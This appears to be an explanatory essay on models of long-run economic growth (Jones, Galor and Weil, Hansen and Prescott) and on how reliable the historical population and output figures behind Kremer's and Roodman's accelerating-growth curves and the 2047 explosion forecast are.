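Before takeoff, income per person fluctuates without rising much. It goes from about $270 in 25,000 BC to $352 in 500 BC, falls to $298 by the start of the Christian era, and stands at $360 in 1500. Jones suggests that growth in places such as ancient Rome did not last because population growth used up the gains in income once the good institutions behind them disappeared. The same institutions have a larger effect in a more populous world, because they lead more people to work on new ideas.

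After takeoff in the simulation, population growth peaks around 2025, and population levels off at slightly more than 25 billion, compared with the UN's expected peak of 10.3 billion. Growth in income per person peaks above 2.5 percent a year around 2125 and then falls gradually towards zero because population has stopped growing, though income per person still rises without limit.

The main weakness is that Jones infers inventors' rewards from population instead of measuring them, so anything else that sped up growth, such as coal or modern science, would look like better rewards. The results also depend on φ. Jones chose 1/2 partly because high values imply that inventors received as much as 5 percent of output around 5000 BC, which he finds implausible. He also assumed that they received 5 percent in the twentieth century. This is plausible, given that advanced economies spend about 3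 percent of output on research and development as statisticians define it, but the twelvefold rise from the nineteenth century depends on it.

### Schooling and smaller families

Another group of models tries to explain stagnation, takeoff and the fall in fertility together. *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor 2005) surveys them. The main idea of the best-known model, from *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997), is that faster technological change makes education more valuable.

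Galor and Weil take this idea from the economist Theodore Schultz. School adds little where farming methods never change, because children learn all they need by watching their parents. When methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and children who can judge new methods do better. They cite a study of India's green revolution, when new crop varieties raised the return to schooling and more children enrolled.

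As in Jones's model, parents divide their time between work and children. Once they earn comfortably more than subsistence, they spend a fixed share of it on children, so

number of children = time for children ÷ (basic time per child + schooling time per child)

For simplicity, every child in the model has a single parent. Suppose parents can spend 30 percent of their time on children and each child takes 15 percent. Each parent then raises two children, and population doubles every generation. If schooling doubles the time each child takes, each parent raises one, and population stays constant. Higher income alone does not change the number of children at this stage. In Kremer's and Jones's models, by contrast, fertility falls because people become richer.

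Poor parents must work most of the time to feed themselves. Better technology lets them earn a living in fewer hours, and they use the extra time to raise more children. This keeps incomes near subsistence.

The rate of technological progress depends on population and schooling. While population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, so parents provide none. Population and technology still grow, and the larger population speeds up progress slightly. Takeoff comes when population is large enough, and progress therefore fast enough, to make schooling worthwhile. Educated children then speed up progress further, which makes schooling more valuable still.

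At first income and population growth both rise, because parents can afford more children even though each child takes more time. Later the extra time per child outweighs the effect of higher income, and population growth falls. If population then stays constant, technology and income continue to grow at a steady rate. In Kremer's model with φ below 1, by contrast, growth fades once population stops rising. Galor and Weil get steady growth because they assume that past discoveries do not make further percentage gains in technology harder, which amounts to setting φ at 1.

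English figures fit the sequence well. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. Fertility in England and Wales kept rising until 1871. In England, annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. The timing alone does not show what caused what, since richer parents might have wanted more schooling for other reasons.

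Galor and Weil also acknowledge that their account of takeoff depends on how technology affects schooling. If the value of schooling rose with the level of technology rather than its rate of change, technology would eventually trigger the takeoff even if population never grew. They prefer to assume that it rises with the rate of change, partly because some inventions of the Industrial Revolution reduced the need for skill. This assumption is reasonable, but much of the importance of population in their model depends on it.

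### A switch from land to industry

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) describes an economy with two ways of producing the same good. One uses land, labour and capital, as farming does. The other, which resembles modern industry, uses labour and capital but no land. Both improve over time for reasons outside the model, so it doesn't rely on population to produce ideas.

In Hansen and Prescott's model, industry is at first too unproductive to cover its wages and capital costs, so everyone uses the land-based technology. The Malthusian condition keeps wages roughly constant while both technologies improve. Eventually industry becomes productive enough to make a profit at those wages, and the takeoff starts as labour and capital move into it. Additional workers no longer have to share a fixed amount of land, so population growth holds incomes back less. In the long run the economy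 behaves like Solow's.

Growth before the switch does not have to accelerate. If farming technology improves by a constant 0.02 percent a year and land's share of output is one-third, population grows by a constant 0.06 percent a year, which matches its actual average rate between AD 1 and 1500. Growth changes when industry starts, without any change in preferences, institutions or the rate of invention.

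The model shows that a dramatic takeoff need not have a dramatic cause. But it assumes that industrial technology improves for thousands of years while nobody uses it. Clockmaking, metalworking and science may have prepared the way for factories, but the model doesn't explain why people did that work or how quickly they did it. It also needs productivity figures from outside the model to explain the date of the takeoff. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, apply the model to data for 1245–1845 to study the timing of England's Industrial Revolution.

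### How to tell the theories apart

All these models can produce a long period of low incomes followed by a takeoff, so reproducing that pattern is weak evidence for any of them. Growth before the takeoff is a better test. If more people were already producing more ideas, and those ideas were supporting more people, growth should have sped up as population rose, long before there were factories. If the takeoff was only a switch to a better technology, growth could have been constant until then.

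In *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, Stutz (2014) concludes that cultural changes long before industry determined the modern population explosion. He extends a model by Joel Cohen in which population growth raises the number of people the Earth can support, and compares it with population estimates from AD 1 onwards. Neither his version nor Cohen's includes a sudden break around 1800, so a good fit shows that a break isn't needed to explain the estimates, but doesn't rule one out.

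In the population figures that Jones takes from Kremer, growth was about 30 times as fast between 1000 and 500 BC as between 10,000 and 5000 BC, while population rose about 16-fold. If those figures are right, growth accelerated strongly long before 1500, which a constant rate of improvement in farming can't explain. But the long pause that followed is hard to explain with the other theories, because population was by then several times larger. Jones can reproduce the pause only by cutting inventors' rewards to nothing and lowering productivity for most of the millennium after 500 BC.

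Economic growth in Western Europe sped up again before most of the region's industrial growth. According to Galor and Weil, output grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6 percent a year between 1700 and 1820. About two-thirds of the growth in each period went into a larger population. Galor and Weil would expect this early in a takeoff, but it also fits a gradual move into industry, so evidence from before 1500 is more useful for choosing between the theories.

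| Theory | Growth before 1500 | Effect of a larger population | What changes at takeoff | Growth after takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman: output feeds every input | Accelerating | Faster growth | All inputs speed up together | Keeps accelerating unless resources run out |
| Jones: ideas and rewards for inventors | Accelerating, with setbacks when rewards fall | Earlier takeoff | More people work on inventions | Fades if population stops growing |
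| Galor and Weil: schooling | Accelerating slightly, with flat incomes | Earlier takeoff | Schooling rises, and fertility falls later | Steady if population is constant |
| Hansen and Prescott: switch to industry | Can be constant | No effect on technology | More output comes from production without land | Steady, as in Solow's model |

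## Where the historical numbers come from and how far they can be trusted

Growth before 1500 would be the best test of these theories, but the figures for that period are the least reliable. Few countries held modern censuses before the nineteenth century. For earlier dates, historians estimated population totals from scattered records, archaeology and their ideas about how many people a given way of life could support. Economists then used those totals to estimate world output.

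### The sources of the population figures

Kremer combined three sources. His figures for before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. For 10,000 BC to 1900 he used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote popular historical atlases. Most of the later figures come from the United Nations.

The first two sources meet at 10,000 BC but disagree about the population then. McEvedy and Jones put it at 4 million, while Kremer's growth rates imply that Deevey put it at about 5.3 million. Kremer lists the 4 million but calculates growth over the preceding 15,000 years from Deevey's figures alone, which gives 0.0031 percent a year. Using McEvedy and Jones's 4 million as the endpoint would have given 0.0012 percent.

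For dates after 200 BC, McEvedy and Jones added up other authors' regional estimates, which were based mainly on historical records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates they had only archaeology and anthropology. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel reports that, as far as he could tell, all of Kremer's estimates for dates between 10,000 and 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

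These seven estimates are 4, 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. Between 4000 and 1000 BC they roughly double every thousand years, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. The thirtyfold rise in the growth rate between the first farmers and 500 BC comes entirely from these numbers, so it is much weaker evidence against a constant rate of improvement in farming than it first appears.

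The later figures involve a lot of guesswork too. The economist Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at them. Their evidence for Burma was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet they gave population figures back to 400 BC. They wrote that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but estimated its population anyway. They were open about the guesswork, and joked that they only occasionally pulled figures out of the sky.

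Guinnane identifies several methods used to fill gaps in the historical population data: working backwards from the first census, assuming steady growth until the late Middle Ages, giving similar countries the same growth rate, and judging how many people a country's economy could have fed. In the resulting estimates, for instance, Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and 35 percent of countries exactly double in population between AD 1 and 1000.

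England's population history shows how inaccurate such estimates can be. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed it by working back from the 1841 census using estimated births, deaths and migration. Guinnane compares their growth rates for England and Wales with those in the atlas.

| Period | McEvedy and Jones, growth per year | Wrigley and Schofield, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
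| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

McEvedy and Jones missed the stagnation of the late seventeenth century altogether, in one of the best-documented countries in the world.

Many of the errors in estimates for different countries would cancel out in a world total if they were independent, but errors from copied growth rates do not. McEvedy and Jones had both China and European Russia growing by one-third in the fifteenth century. By their figures, China had nearly a third of the world's people in 1200, so a wrong guess about China alone could noticeably change the estimate of world growth in the fifteenth century.

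Even modern figures are less certain than they look. Garfinkel recalls that in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population still differed by up to 15 percent. But errors of that size are small compared with the growth of the past two centuries.

### Agreement between the estimates

Different authors' estimates of world population often agree closely. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen 2015) takes this agreement as a sign of exceptionally good data, because the estimates for AD 400 to 1850 lie within 10 percent of their average.

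That argument is weak because the authors mostly didn't work independently. As Guinnane points out, McEvedy and Jones themselves explained that their world totals agree with earlier ones largely by construction. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, finds that most authors make small changes to previous estimates, which were themselves adjustments of older ones. Jean-Noël Biraben, who published another widely used series, wrote that he and his colleagues had no time to search for new evidence. They collected published figures, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past.

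The demographer John Durand graded an earlier set of estimates, by Colin Clark, from A to D. Most received a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a growth rate without specific evidence for the place or period. Outside China, no estimate for a date before 1750 scored above a C. Kremer's results also hold with the series by Deevey, Clark and Durand, but these series rely on much the same evidence and assumptions, so this is a weaker check than three independent measurements would be.

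Newberry considers HYDE, a database of past population and land use, the best available source from 5000 BC onwards, but for the early period it is nearly identical to the atlas. HYDE's compilers put the uncertainty at 10 percent in 1800, 25 percent in 1700, 75 percent in AD 1 and 95 percent in 10,000 BC, and they also give a second range twice as wide. These margins are partly the compilers' judgement, but they are a better guide to the possible error than the agreement between authors.

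### What an error in AD 1 would do

One uncertain population figure can determine whether growth appears to have sped up before 1500. Kremer gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table changes only the AD 1 figure.

| Population in AD 1 | Average growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Average growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
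| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With Kremer's population figure for AD 1, growth becomes about 60 percent faster after that date. If the true population was 36 percent higher, growth did not change, and if it was 50 percent higher, growth slowed. Both errors are well within HYDE's margin of 75 percent.

The result is so sensitive because the later period is much shorter. Raising the AD 1 population estimate by half adds 0.004 percentage points to the earlier growth rate, where the change is spread over 10,000 years, but takes 0.027 points off the later rate, where it is spread over 1,500 years.

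McEvedy and Jones chose a population for AD 1 about 100 million lower than the total for AD 1000, partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" by which, in their view, all scholars described population growth. If 255 million people had been alive in AD 1, population would have stayed almost flat for the next thousand years. That may have happened, but they had assumed from the start that it didn't.

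The choice of end date matters too. To argue that growth accelerated before industrialization, Kremer compared growth before AD 1 with growth from AD 1 to 1600, which was 0.073 percent a year in his figures. If there were 255 million people in AD 1, the later rate would be just under 0.05 percent, still slightly faster than before AD 1. But the later period includes the sixteenth century, when population grew about 0.25 percent a year. Garfinkel thinks that potatoes and maize from the Americas may explain much of the surge after 1500, in which case the surge partly reflects a single unusual event.

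None of this puts the later acceleration in doubt. Kremer's figures give average growth of 0.34 percent a year between 1500 and 1900. If population had always grown that fast, the 425 million people alive in 1500 would have descended from a single person around 4400 BC. Growth must have been much slower for most of the time before 1500, but we cannot tell from the figures whether it was already speeding up.

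### Random errors and shared errors

Kremer predicted that larger populations would grow faster. He knew that his data were poor, but argued that many random, independent errors would make a real link between size and growth look weaker than it is. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date will seem too fast, so a small population will appear to have grown quickly. If the estimate is too high, a large population will appear to have grown slowly.

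This is correct on average, over many errors. But an estimate that is too low makes growth look too slow before that date and too fast after it, so a single low figure in the middle of a series can create a false acceleration, as may have happened with AD 1. Random errors would produce a false slowdown just as often, but they can't cancel out when a comparison depends on one date, and McEvedy and Jones did not choose their figure for that date at random.

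Kremer's argument also does not cover errors that come from a shared belief about how population grew. He called this a more serious problem. His answer was that McEvedy and Jones seemed to believe that population jumped after a great invention such as farming and then levelled off, which differs from his own model. He added that if they had filled gaps by assuming constant growth, this would have hidden any acceleration.

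That holds within each gap, but the figures at either end still determine how estimated growth in one period compares with the next. An author who believes that farmers multiplied slowly at first and faster as their technology improved will choose figures that show growth accelerating, whether or not it did. McEvedy and Jones often inferred population from the state of an economy, so a link between technology and population in their data may partly reflect this method.

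Guinnane also objects to how McEvedy and Jones rounded their figures. They rounded populations below a million to the nearest 100,000, but those above 100 million to the nearest 5 million. The size of the error therefore depends on the size of the population, contrary to what economists usually assume about random errors. This can matter a good deal in comparisons between countries. But rounding a world total of 170 million to the nearest 5 million changes it by at most 1.5 percent, so the guesswork in the estimates is a much bigger problem.

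If every estimate were half the true population, the growth rates would still be right. Kremer also notes that growth in the distant past was so close to zero that even a large proportional error in it is small in absolute terms. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to show that prehistoric growth was far slower than modern growth, but not to distinguish a rate of 0.03 percent from one of 0.06 percent.

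### How economists estimated world output

For years before the nineteenth century, the output series rest mostly on the same population figures. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated population and income for most of the world's countries, in some cases back to AD 1. For population before 1500 he relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones, though he revised 23 percent of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. He preferred their figures for Africa because they had assumed "a more dynamic growth process" there. Guinnane points out that Maddison was choosing population estimates because he agreed with a view of the African economy, and that neither he nor McEvedy and Jones gave independent evidence for that view.

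Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), a reprint of a 1998 paper by Bradford DeLong, describes his own method and the alternative that Maddison preferred. The alternative assumes that before 1500 the average person everywhere lived close to subsistence, and therefore that output grew exactly as fast as population. From 1500 to 1820, it assumes that income per person stayed constant in Asia and Africa but grew by 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe and by 0.2 percent in Western Europe.

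DeLong instead inferred income from population growth. He started with Kremer's population figures and Maddison's estimates of income per person since 1820. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person, in 1990 dollars. He explained this with the Malthusian condition, then used the relationship to estimate earlier incomes from earlier population growth, which he described as a way to "make data up out of thin air" when data were lacking.

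If the world had 170 million people in AD 1, the long averages in the table above show population growth rising by 0.024 percentage points after that date, and the method's estimate of income per person rises by about $28. If it had 255 million, population growth falls, and estimated income falls by about $9. Because the output series speeds up or slows down with the population series, it can't provide independent evidence of acceleration. AI Impacts found a growth exponent of 0.5 to 0.75 in DeLong's series, but that series uses independent estimates of income only for the period after 1820.

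DeLong also offered a check that does not use population figures. Skeletons suggest that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today, and that heights had no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. This is good evidence that most people were poor and stayed poor. But if income per person barely changed, output grew at about the same rate as population, so the heights add no new evidence about whether growth was speeding up.

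DeLong's preferred series includes a further adjustment for the period after 1800. He estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending is on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied modern income by four. Spread over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. He called the adjustment somewhat arbitrary and published a version without it. Newberry prefers that version and rejects the Maddison alternative because it assumes most of the answer. But DeLong also assumes a great deal, since a relationship observed for little more than a century need not have held for ancient farmers, let alone for foragers.

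### Radiocarbon dates as a measure of population

Archaeologists have another way to estimate population, independent of McEvedy and Jones. Living things absorb a small amount of radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, seeds or bone. In 1987 John Rick proposed counting these dates, on the assumption that more people leave more datable material. Each date is a range of possible years, so researchers usually add up the probabilities from all the dates in a region to produce a curve. The curve shows whether population rose or fell, but not how many people there were.

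In many regions the curve rises around the start of farming, and in several it later falls. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) finds a marked rise when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago, a peak some 600 years later and then a long decline. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) reports similar collapses across Europe. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) finds that growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed about a century after people began farming rice. *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record* (Roe and Hinz, 2024) notes that it is still unclear whether early farming itself led to these declines or they depended on other conditions.

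Over longer periods the booms and busts may average out. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) found that population worldwide grew by about 0.04 percent a year during most of the Holocene, the warm period that began nearly 12,000 years ago. Societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. For Europe and the Near East, *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* (Silva and Vander Linden, 2017) also found nearly steady growth, at 0.044 percent a year, although population rose above the trend for about 500 years as farming spread through Europe.

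These rates are close to Kremer's average of 0.037 percent for 10,000 BC to AD 1, but in Kremer's table most of the growth comes late. Between 10,000 and 5000 BC, population grows by only a quarter, from 4 to 5 million, whereas a steady 0.04 percent would have increased it more than sevenfold. If the radiocarbon studies are right, the acceleration among early farmers in Kremer's figures did not happen. Newberry cites a 2011 study of human DNA which found instead that farming raised population growth fivefold, but considers genetic methods too unreliable as yet for questions about world population.

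Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, studied eight large regions on six continents and found that population grew in waves lasting 365 years on average, among both foragers and farmers. In most waves, the growth rate first rose as population increased, then fell. They attribute the rise to the same feedback between people and technology that operated in the Industrial Revolution, and the fall to competition for resources.

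The shape of the waves is weaker evidence for feedback than it seems. Lima and colleagues smoothed their curves over 200 years and picked out periods of uninterrupted growth. In a smooth curve, any period of growth between two pauses must begin with the growth rate rising from zero and end with it falling to zero, whatever the cause. Even if feedback did speed up growth within each wave, that would not show that growth became faster over thousands of years, as Kremer's hypothesis requires.

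Climate may have produced the waves instead. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) finds cycles of growth on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, often in step with changes in the sun's activity. In Europe, population grew more when the climate was stable, while average conditions mattered little. *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (Freeman, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to invention. In its account, new ways of producing food drive roughly exponential growth for thousands of years, but the gains eventually level off and can leave populations vulnerable to large declines. This partly fits the loop between people and ideas, but it lacks lasting acceleration.

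### Objections to radiocarbon evidence

Archaeologists disagree about how far to trust these curves. *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates* (Crema, 2022) reviews the main problems. Small samples produce peaks and dips by chance, and no fixed number of dates is always enough, because detecting a small change in population takes far more dates than detecting a large one. Adding up probabilities also hides uncertainty, because ten dates that certainly belong to a century count the same as a hundred that each have a one-in-ten chance of belonging to it.

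Archaeologists do not choose what to date at random, either. They may date early farming sites more often because they want to know when farming arrived, which would create an apparent population boom where researchers expect one. In one European database, more than half of the 4,213 sites have a single date, while one site has 184. Researchers often correct for this by merging dates from the same site that are close together in time. But this counts occupied sites, and the number of people at each site can change. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* gives farming sites two to eight times as many people as foraging sites.

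Older remains have also had longer to decay or wash away, which makes early populations look too small and growth too fast. When Silva and Vander Linden corrected for this, their estimate of the growth rate fell by almost a quarter, to 0.034 percent a year. Converting radiocarbon ages into calendar years can also create false peaks, and they suspect that a large peak about 9,500 years ago is one of these.

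Other evidence supports the method in some places. In the American Southwest, tree rings give much more precise dates for building timber. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* (2020) finds that the tree-ring and radiocarbon curves both rise until the late thirteenth century and then fall rapidly. In Europe, the share of young people in cemeteries, which indicates birth rates, also agrees with the radiocarbon curves. These checks show that the curves can detect large rises and falls, but a slow change in the growth rate over several thousand years is harder to measure. *How climate, Indigenous people, and fire shaped Brazil's Araucaria Forests* (2026) still calls radiocarbon dates "potentially useful but imperfect proxies" and uses them only for a broad overview. Garfinkel estimated about a one in three chance that radiocarbon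 dates are almost useless for deciding between a long acceleration and a single transition.

For that question, the most awkward gap is in the recent past. Archaeologists use radiocarbon less for periods they can date more cheaply and precisely in other ways, so the curves of radiocarbon dates fall towards the present even where population was rising. The fall begins at different times in different regions, which makes worldwide comparisons difficult for the centuries after AD 1, when growth speeds up in Kremer's figures.

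## Fitting one accelerating curve to history

Kremer fitted a single accelerating curve to the long historical record of world population, and Roodman did the same for gross world product. Both curves closely match the estimates, which are partly guesswork, and both reach infinity in the first half of this century.

### Kremer's regressions

Kremer used linear regression, which finds the straight line that comes closest to a set of points. He divided the million years up to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with average growth during it. His line is

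growth in percent a year = −0.002 + 0.524 × population in billions

Each additional billion people therefore goes with another 0.524 percentage points of yearly growth. The standard error, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be by chance, is 0.026, about a twentieth of the estimate.

The null hypothesis was that technology improves at a pace unrelated to population. Population would then grow exponentially, so the coefficient would be zero and the constant term positive. Kremer's model predicts a positive coefficient and a constant of zero, and the regression results match both predictions.

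| Start of period | Population (billions) | Growth on the line | Growth in Kremer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 0.050 | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 0.170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 0.425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1.625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

Kremer's line is close for 1500 and 1900, but growth after 1000 BC was nearly six times as fast as the line implies. The regression gives that error little weight because it is only 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.44 in 1960. The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, but most of that variation comes from the last two centuries.

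At the 1960 population, the line gives growth of 1.58 percent a year, so population would become infinite after 63 years (1 ÷ 0.0158), in about 2023. That is close to the date von Foerster and his colleagues found, because they fitted nearly the same equation to similar figures.

The oldest figures have little effect on the result. For the 27 periods after 200 BC, the coefficient is 0.537 (standard error 0.033). Kremer also tried eleven periods of nearly equal length (ten of about 200 years and a last one from 1800 to 1990) and got a coefficient of 1.11 (standard error 0.155).

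The higher coefficient mostly reflects the longer periods. Growth speeds up within each period, so the average over two centuries is well above the starting rate. With a coefficient of 0.524, the 1800 population of 900 million would grow 0.47 percent a year at first but average 1.19 percent over the next 190 years. The actual average was 0.94 percent.

The eleven-period regression also depends heavily on modern growth. Dropping the period from 1800 to 1990 gives a coefficient of 0.50 (standard error 0.19). Dropping the period from 1600 to 1800 as well lowers it to 0.36 (standard error 0.35), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

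In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports a similar result. He used population figures up to 1700 and let the growth exponent B vary instead of fixing it at 1. He estimated B to be between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that population is too noisy over short periods for such a test, and that comparing dates far apart would be better. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700 and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much. But he accepted that the argument depends on the AD 1 figure. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a much more plausible hundredfold. Garfinkel replied that one unusually fast stretch could be noise. Neither method can settle the question, because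 there are so few reliable figures before 1700.

Kremer also estimated the exponent B directly from the full record and got values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he stopped at 1960 or 1980. He advised treating these estimates cautiously because quite different exponents fit almost equally well.

### Checks on the residuals

The residuals are the gaps between actual growth and the line. If the line describes the process correctly, they should show no pattern.

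Two quantities that both rise over time can seem related even when they aren't. A warning sign is residuals that wander away from zero and don't return. Kremer tested for this and got a test statistic of −4.25, just past the −4.23 needed to rule it out at the 1 percent level.

Growth averaged over a thousand years should also vary less than growth averaged over ten. Kremer found that the residuals fit this pattern, so he gave longer periods more weight, which lowered the coefficient only slightly, to 0.504. In this weighted version, population was a statistically significant predictor of growth even using only data up to 4000 BC, and it remained one as he added later data.

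The results were worse for serial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring residuals to resemble each other. The usual measure, the Durbin–Watson statistic, is about 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more alike. It was 1.10 in Kremer's main regression and 0.84 in the weighted one, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.45 and 0.58 between successive residuals.

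He suggested that the relationship may have changed around 200 BC, perhaps because people before then were still settling new land. Allowing for changes then and in 1970 raises the statistic to 1.73. When he ended the data in 1960, he also found a change in 1800, and thought that research productivity might have risen around then. As he pointed out, anyone who searches for breaks will find some by chance. But if the breaks are real, a single curve doesn't describe the whole record.

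### Roodman's model of random shocks

Kremer's regression treats each residual as a random shock whose effects end with its period, but in an accelerating process shocks have lasting effects. After a plague, the smaller population grows more slowly, which delays everything that follows, while an early invention brings later growth forward. Roodman adds that Kremer's equation is inconsistent, because applying it over two five-year steps gives a different range of outcomes than applying it once over ten years.

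Roodman's model instead divides time into infinitely short steps, each with its own small shock. Informally, the equation is

growth rate = s × GWP^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for steady gains or losses, such as people forgetting knowledge. Each shock changes GWP, and the new GWP determines growth in the next step. Roodman took the mathematics from finance, where similar equations describe randomly fluctuating prices.

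To compare the two methods, he simulated histories in which B was 0.552 and tried to recover that value with each. The estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his own. The test favoured his method because his model had generated the histories, but it shows how imprecise Kremer's method can be if growth follows that model.

Roodman mildly preferred to start in 10,000 BC, because the figures before then are even more speculative and language had by that time changed how inventions spread. After 1950 he used one figure per decade, plus 2019, because yearly figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse. He also gave the most ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He reported the alternatives too:

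| Data used | Growth exponent (B) | Median year of infinite GWP | Chance of never exploding, from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | almost none |
| From 10,000 BC, all figures | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 1 million BC, all figures | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |

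### The forecast of 2047

In the preferred version, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, and half of the simulated futures starting from 2019 reach infinite GWP by 2047. Roodman gives that median a 95 percent range of plus or minus 16 years, which reflects uncertainty in fitting the model. Random shocks create a separate spread around the median. With his best-fitting values, about nine in ten simulated futures reach infinite GWP between 2039 and 2059.

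If the equation is exactly right, the chance that gross world product never explodes to infinity is about 1 in 10^69. The chance that the equation is wrong is vastly larger. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, yet it remained almost inevitable.

The last column of the table shows how much such probabilities depend on the choice of data. Fitted to all the figures from a million years ago onward, the model gives early humans only a 2 percent chance of ever reaching an economic explosion. Fitted to figures from 10,000 BC onward, with one per decade after 1950, it implies that the explosion was practically certain. Roodman suggests that the 2 percent figure may mean we are lucky to be here, but he also says that the model is surely incomplete.

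To test the effect of errors in the early figures, he lowered them all, by up to 63 percent for the oldest, and then raised them by up to 172 percent. The median date moved only to 2050 with the lower figures and 2043 with the higher ones. But this test shifts neighbouring figures in the same direction, so it does not cover an error in a single figure, such as the one for AD 1.

The forecast is more sensitive to recent figures. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later, 2047. With DeLong's output series, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

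Applied to population, the same method gives a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate, and a median date of 2175. It works badly for income per person. Half of the simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC reach infinite income by about 6800 BC, because the model can't produce thousands of years of flat income followed by a sudden rise. Roodman had warned that a one-variable model suits GWP better than income, because it leaves out the Malthusian condition.

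### Where the model fails

Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated histories, but this close match is a weak test of his model because he fitted it to the same history. For a harder test, he fitted the model only to the figures before a given date, simulated growth up to that date, and checked where actual GWP fell among the results. He did this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019.

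GWP in 1820 was $741 billion in 1990 dollars, at the 95th percentile of the simulations. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the simulations for those years took the 1820 figure into account. If the model were right, the chance of three particular observations in a row all being above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

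Since 1990 the errors have gone the other way. GWP in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was low compared with the simulations, because growth was slower and steadier than the model predicted. One would expect a run of high values followed by a run of low ones if growth had stepped up once and then levelled off.

In a separate check of the fit to all the data, the percentiles are spread about as evenly as they should be, although with only 35 observations the test could easily miss a problem. But they fail the test for serial correlation, with a p-value of 0.007, which means a pattern this strong would appear less than 1% of the time if the model were correct.

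### The forecast against events since 2019

Roodman also drew a simpler curve without random shocks, which reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and infinity in 2047. By his figures, GWP on this curve is proportional to t raised to the power of about −1.8, where t is the number of years left until 2047, so we can calculate its value for other years. The table compares the curve with his GWP series, in trillions of 1990 dollars.

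| Year | Fitted curve | GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 31 | 37 |
| 2010 | 48 | 54 |
| 2019 | 79 | 74 |
| 2026 | about 130 | about 90 to 94 (extrapolated) |

Roodman's series ends in 2019. The last row extends it at 2.9 percent a year, the growth rate in its final year, and at 3.6 percent, the average for the 2010s. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because the world economy shrank in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic. Either way, GWP was above the curve until about 2016 and is now about 30 percent below it. GWP would have had to grow nearly 9 percent a year from 2019 to catch up by 2026.

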